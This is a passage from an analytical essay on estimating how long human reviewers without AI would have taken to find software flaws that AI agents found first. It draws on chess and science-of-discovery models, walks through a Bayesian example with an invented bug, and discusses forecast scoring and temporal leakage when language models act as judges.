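Maia, a chess program that Reid McIlroy-Young and colleagues described in 2020, comes closer to specifying a reference searcher. It predicts the move that a person of a given strength would make, whereas ordinary chess programs look for the best move. The researchers trained nine versions on 12 million games each, for players rated from about 1100 to 1900 on the website Lichess.

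They tested the versions on games not used in training. Maia predicted the human move about half the time, more often than ordinary chess programs did, even when those were weakened to a human level. More importantly for judging difficulty, each version predicted moves best for players near the rating it was trained on, so the versions had captured some of the difference between weaker and stronger players.

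This lets us estimate which players would find a move hard. If a position has one winning move, and the version for 1100-rated players gives it a 2% chance while the version for 1900-rated players gives it 30%, the move would be hard for a casual player and fairly accessible to a strong club player. But the validation covers moves chosen in ordinary play, often within seconds. It doesn't measure how many players would find the move if they were told there was a win and given an hour. To estimate that, researchers would have to compare Maia's probabilities with how often people solve chess puzzles and how long they take.

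A model like Maia for code review would need skill ratings for reviewers and a large record of their decisions, both of which exist for chess but not for security. Reviewers would have to earn their ratings on programs with known flaws, since experience did not predict success in the Berkeley study. Each version of Maia learned from around 700 million decisions, assuming about 60 moves per game, counting both players. Recording even a thousandth as many review decisions would take about 7,000 hours at 100 decisions an hour. A language model already trained on code could probably learn from fewer, but its training data may also describe the flaws, in which case it would no longer resemble a reviewer who hadn't read about them.

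### Discoveries that lie between experts

AlphaGo's network and Maia model one person making one choice. In *Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence* (2023), Jamshid Sourati and James Evans instead modelled which ideas a whole scientific community was in a position to have.

Researchers connected papers to their authors and to the materials and properties they mention, then simulated random walks through these connections. Starting from a property, such as turning heat into electricity, a walk might go to a paper about it, then to one of its authors, then to another paper by that author and a material studied there. If many walks lead from the property to a material, plenty of scientists know about both, and one of them may well think of connecting the two. If hardly any do, the connection may be true, but hardly anyone is in a position to notice it.

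Sourati and Evans tested the model by giving it only the literature up to a certain date and checking its predictions against later discoveries in energy materials, new uses for existing drugs, and COVID-19 treatments and vaccines. Its predictions were up to 400% more precise when it used information about who wrote the papers than when it used the papers' content alone. It could also predict, to some extent, which scientists would make the discoveries. Sourati and Evans then reversed the model to look for what they call "alien" hypotheses, which seem scientifically promising but lie far from any group of experts.

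The evidence is stronger for predicting human discoveries than for generating alien ones. Later papers can confirm that people made a predicted discovery, but they can't establish that people would never have made an alien one, only that they haven't yet. Some of the alien candidates may also turn out to be false. Sourati and Evans could use theoretical calculations to check how promising these candidates looked, but not how long people would have taken to find them.

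A similar model for software could use code histories, audit reports and bounty records to link people to the components they have changed or audited and to the kinds of flaw they have reported. Finding Java4Shell required knowledge of both Java's internals and recent vector instructions, so the model would search for people with both kinds of knowledge, or for pairs of collaborators who have both between them. Researchers could test the model by withholding the last two years of discoveries and having it predict which components people found flaws in and who found them.

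Even a successful version would mainly estimate how many qualified people were likely to look. It might show that only six people in the world with the right knowledge were likely to look at a decoder, but not whether one of them would notice the mistake in an hour or in a month. Timing a few of them on comparable code would provide that estimate. The records would also have to distinguish people who worked with AI from those who didn't, or the model would learn to predict what people can find with AI agents. Making this distinction gets harder every year, so records from before 2025 may be the best training data for a model of unaided reviewers.

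## How can the evidence be combined into one estimate and checked?

How many people were likely to look at a decoder and how long each would have needed there are separate quantities, and an estimator who mixes them early can't separate them later. For a single finding, it helps to work in a fixed order:

1. Describe the reference searcher, and decide whether the question is about hours of work or about discovery by a date.
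2. Write down a spread of possible hours, based on similar findings with known human times.
3. Adjust the spread for the attention the code had already received, for any rediscovery and for the results of replays.
4. Report a range of hours and, separately, the probability that someone would have made the finding by a stated date.

The second step should come before the third, because an estimator who already knows that a replay failed will probably pick harder findings for comparison. The second step should also produce a spread rather than one typical figure, because a group of flaws that "takes about 100 hours" may consist of many that take 20 and a few that take 2,000. Gelman, Krefman and colleagues (2026) similarly suggest that people planning experiments first think about how an effect varies from case to case, so that their guess at its average is realistic.

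### An invented bug

Suppose an AI agent finds a 12-year-old memory error in the part of an image library that reads colour profiles. The reference searcher is an experienced code reviewer assigned to look for memory errors in this one component, who may use fuzzers but not AI. Let T be the average number of hours such a reviewer would need to find this error.

The estimator has reliable human times for 20 similar flaws, corrected for the people who gave up. Two of the flaws took about 10 hours on average, four took 30, five took 100, five took 300, three took 1,000 and one took 3,000. The share of flaws at each time is the first estimate of the distribution of T.

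There are two pieces of evidence. Five years ago, a security firm spent 80 hours on the component and missed the flaw. After the AI's discovery, six reviewers who hadn't heard of it searched the component in a blind replay for up to 20 hours each. One found the flaw after 10 hours and the other five ran out of time, so the six worked 110 hours in total for one success.

By the survival formula, the firm's chance of missing the flaw was exp(−80/T). The replay contributes exp(−110/T) for the hours worked and 1/T for the success. Multiplying everything together gives

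new weight ∝ first weight × (1/T) × exp(−190/T)

and the estimator then rescales the weights so that they add up to 100%.

| Average hours needed (T) | First estimate | After the audit | After the audit and the replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 30 | 20% | 3% | 1% |
| 100 | 25% | 22% | 39% |
| 300 | 25% | 38% | 46% |
| 1,000 | 15% | 27% | 13% |
| 3,000 | 5% | 10% | 2% |

The failed audit makes the short times unlikely, and the one success in the replay makes the very long ones unlikely.

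These are averages, and any one reviewer may be lucky or unlucky. Allowing for that, the estimator would report that one reviewer in ten would find the flaw within about 18 hours, half within 145, and nine in ten within 810. Before the evidence was included, these estimates were 6, 82 and 1,000 hours.

That is still a wide range, but much of the width comes from luck. Even if we knew T exactly, the top of the range would be 22 times the bottom. The top is also less certain than the median. If the estimator had started by giving all six rows equal weight, the median would rise only to about 175 hours, but the top would rise to about 1,300.

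Whether anyone else found the flaw affects the estimate in the same way. Suppose people spent 16 hours on the component while the developers prepared a fix, and nobody else reported the flaw. The weight on 100 hours would fall only from 39% to 36%. A second report from someone working without AI would change the estimate much more, because it would add another factor of 1/T.

All these figures are for a reviewer who was told which component to examine. For someone who searched the whole library and spent a tenth of their time on this component, the range would be about 180 to 8,100 hours.

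### From hours to years

To estimate when someone would have found the flaw, we also need to know how many hours a year skilled people would have spent on the component. Suppose the estimator can say only that the number is probably between 10 and 200.

| | 10 hours a year | 200 hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| Found within one year | 6% | 59% |
| Found within five years | 24% | 92% |
| Median wait | about 14 years | about 9 months |

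The flaw and the reviewers' skill are the same in both columns. A headline claim that people would have needed another 14 years could be right, but the flaw would be no harder to find than if the wait had been nine months.

An estimator who thinks the two rates are equally likely should average the probabilities of discovery they imply, which gives a 58% chance within five years. Averaging the rates instead gives 105 hours a year and an 83% chance. That is too high because the extra hours in the busy case add less and less to the chance of discovery once the flaw has probably been found.

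### Counting the same years twice

A company announcing this bug might say that it had survived for 12 years and escaped a professional audit. If the audit was the only time anyone looked, the 12 years are not further evidence that the bug was hard to find. Counting the audit's 80 hours twice would raise the median from 145 hours to about 185.

The error is usually larger, because people guess how much attention the years represent. An estimator might count the audit and then assume that such a popular library gets 50 hours of review a year, or 600 hours over 12 years. If the records show only the 80 hours, the estimator has counted the same period twice, the second time from a guess. The median rises to about 420 hours, nearly three times what it should be.

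The first estimate can also include the effect of age. If the 20 comparison flaws were all chosen because they had survived for at least ten years, their times already reflect survival, and the estimator shouldn't adjust for it again. Replays can be overcounted too, because four failures by closely related models provide little more evidence than one. None of these failures should enter the formula as though a person had done the searching.

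### Scoring an estimate of a search that never happened

We can't observe how long people would have taken to find a flaw that a machine found first, but we can test the people who estimate it, just as we earlier suggested testing experts on tasks of known length. Suppose judges estimate times for 40 findings, 20 of which have recorded human times, and the judges don't know the times or which findings have them. Their accuracy on those 20 is some evidence of their accuracy on the other 20. The recorded findings should be obscure, because a judge who remembers the case may also remember how long it took.

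The judges should estimate the chance that a reviewer would find the flaw within, say, 40 hours. Unlike a question about the average time, this has a definite answer even for someone who stopped at 40 hours without success. The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score,

(p − y)²

where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the reviewer succeeded and 0 otherwise. Lower is better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. If 30% of reviewers succeed, a judge who said 30% scores 0.21 on average and a judge who said 70% scores 0.37.

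Judges should also have to beat a simple rule, such as giving every flaw the average success rate for its type. In the forecasting tournaments described in *Insights into accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change*, social scientists were on average no more accurate than simple statistical models, such as one that repeats the historical average. Those with expertise in the subject did better.

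Judges can also predict the outcome of a blind replay before anyone runs it. For the invented bug, the final estimate implies that about two of ten new reviewers would succeed within 40 hours. Under that estimate, six or more successes would have only about a 4% chance, so that result would be a good reason to lower it. But a short replay does little to distinguish between long search times. All ten reviewers would fail 67% of the time if T were 1,000 hours and 88% of the time if it were 3,000.

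### Predictions collected before the results

Social scientists have the most experience of collecting judgments before anyone knows the answer. *Predict science to improve science* (DellaVigna, Pope and Vivalt, 2019) argues for doing this routinely. Readers often say a finding isn't surprising, and nobody can check that claim without a record of what experts expected. A record would also help researchers who find no effect, since they could show that experts had expected one. Over time, it would show whose predictions deserve more weight.

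On the Social Science Prediction Platform, researchers post a short survey about a study and other people predict its results. Behavioral Scientist's *Solving the Problem of “Obviousness” with Prediction Platforms* explains that researchers can look at the predictions before running the study and change the design if people disagree about something important.

In *Forecasting Social Science*, DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) analysed the first 100 projects on the Social Science Prediction Platform, which had attracted 53,298 forecasts. Results were available for 66 of the projects. Forecasters generally expected treatments to work better than they did, but the average forecast was a good guide to which effects would be large. Academics did slightly better than other people, though expertise in the study's own field didn't help. Forecasters who were more confident were less accurate. The platform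 recommends averaging even a small group's forecasts, moving the average towards realistic benchmarks, and giving more weight to forecasters who have been accurate before.

An earlier experiment by DellaVigna and Pope shows how much averaging can help. They asked 208 academic experts to predict how 15 treatments would affect people's effort on a simple task. *Predicting experimental results* reports that the average forecast had a correlation of 0.77 with the results, where 1 would be perfect, and was more accurate than 96% of the individual experts. Confidence was to some extent a sign of accuracy in that study, especially among non-experts, but it is better to measure judges' accuracy than to infer it from how sure they sound.

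A security firm could collect similar predictions while a flaw is still secret, using the precautions described earlier so that the questions don't give the answer away. This would protect against hindsight by recording whether experts thought the component was promising before they knew about the bug. But social scientists can score forecasts once they run the study, whereas a security firm seldom pays people to search for a flaw it already knows about. Without such a replay, the firm can't tell how accurate the judges were.

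It is also uncertain how well the finding about expertise applies to software, because predicting how long someone would take to notice a fault in vector code probably requires more specialised knowledge than predicting how much a small payment will motivate people.

### Models that have not heard about the flaw

A language model trained before a flaw was disclosed could serve as a judge without hindsight, whereas human experts hear about a famous flaw within days. The model could look at 20 components, estimate how an auditor would divide their time among them, and answer the same questions hundreds of times.

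It is hard to make sure that the model doesn't already know the answer. Researchers have run into this problem when backtesting AI forecasters, which means testing them on past events. *WorldReasoner* (2026) reports that one model's accuracy fell from 69.2% to 52.7% when the researchers removed questions about events that were already under way before its training ended.

Telling a newer model to ignore information from its training doesn't solve the problem. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 477 forecasting questions. The models did much better on events from before their training cutoffs than on later ones, and telling them to use only information from before 2023 removed just 48% of that advantage. Models trained to reason at length kept a larger advantage than the others, although their written reasoning almost never mentioned events from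 2023 or later. A judge's explanation is therefore poor evidence of whether its training data described the flaw.

Asking the model what it knows is unreliable too. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, tested models on past prices, economic statistics and interest-rate decisions. GPT-5 answered 76% correctly, compared with about 27% by chance, but said it knew the answer only 38% of the time. When told to answer as of an earlier date, it almost never said it knew the outcomes, but its accuracy hardly changed.

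The developer's stated cutoff is a better guide, but Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that it may cover only the main training data and not material added later. The safe limit is the model's release date, as long as nobody has since added newer facts to its standing instructions. For Java4Shell, even a model released just before the November disclosure might be too recent, because a fix had reportedly been public since September.

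A model with web access can also look the answer up. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tried to prevent this with the date filters of two search engines. For 71% of questions on Google and 81% on DuckDuckGo, at least one result still contained important information from after the cutoff date. Some pages had been updated after publication, and others had recent headlines in a sidebar. Giving a model the pages with the most serious leaks improved its Brier score from 0.24 to about 0.1. Pages about software are likely to have the same problem, because projects add security warnings to old release notes.

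A frozen archive is safer because researchers don't have to trust the model to obey a cutoff date. In *Hindcast*, Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2026) stored about 18 million Reddit posts and comments and set a separate cutoff for each question. The archive returns nothing written after that cutoff. For a vulnerability, the archive could contain old releases of the program, mailing lists and bug reports up to the day before anyone revealed the flaw.

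The question can give away the answer even when the model and the archive are free of leaked information. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a question, posed as if in 2021, about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A forecaster who knows that the question is being scored in 2025 can work out that the answer is no, because a yes could not have been confirmed until she turned 100 in 2026. A question about a single decoder has the same problem, so the organisers should ask a model about several components, as they would human experts.

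### Does a clean model judge well?

Leakage is hard to measure afterwards. The usual check compares a model's scores before and after its training cutoff, but Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, found that four of five leading models failed a similar check on questions they couldn't have memorised. Models simply know more about the period near their cutoff, which looks the same as leakage. They also show that a little leakage matters a lot. If a model moves its forecast a fraction w of the way towards an outcome it remembers, its squared error falls by

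1 − (1 − w)²

so moving halfway removes 75% of the error. To separate leakage from ordinary knowledge, they recommend looking for a sudden jump at a known cutoff or comparing the model with an older one that can't have seen the answers.

An older model may also be too weak to be a useful judge. Qian and colleagues tested three families of small models trained only on text from before fixed dates, and their accuracy was close to chance even for the years their training covered. A strong model, by contrast, may find the flaw while reading the code. It could then overestimate how many people would find it, just as the students who spotted the difference between the two photographs greatly overestimated how many others would.

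If the judge learns about the flaw, its hindsight bias may differ from a person's. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, gave models everyday situations, told them what had happened and asked them to predict from the situation alone. In the four setups given this test, including versions of GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, the models rated the outcome slightly less likely than when they hadn't been told what happened. They seem to have overcorrected, although the situations came from a public collection that they may have seen in training.

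That result may not carry over to searches. In *From Hindsight to Foresight* (2026), ten models picked out useful medical evidence much more often when they could see the whole case than when they had to request information step by step, even though they never saw the diagnosis. A judge that sees all the relevant code together may similarly underestimate how long it takes to gather that code.

Even without leakage or hindsight, we know little about how well models estimate human time. In METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), a model's estimates for 34 pieces of work were typically within a factor of two or three of people's own estimates. But nobody had timed the work without AI, so we can't tell how accurate either set of estimates was. A model judge should therefore take the same test as the human judges, estimating times for findings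 whose known human times are hidden, before anyone relies on its estimate for a new finding.
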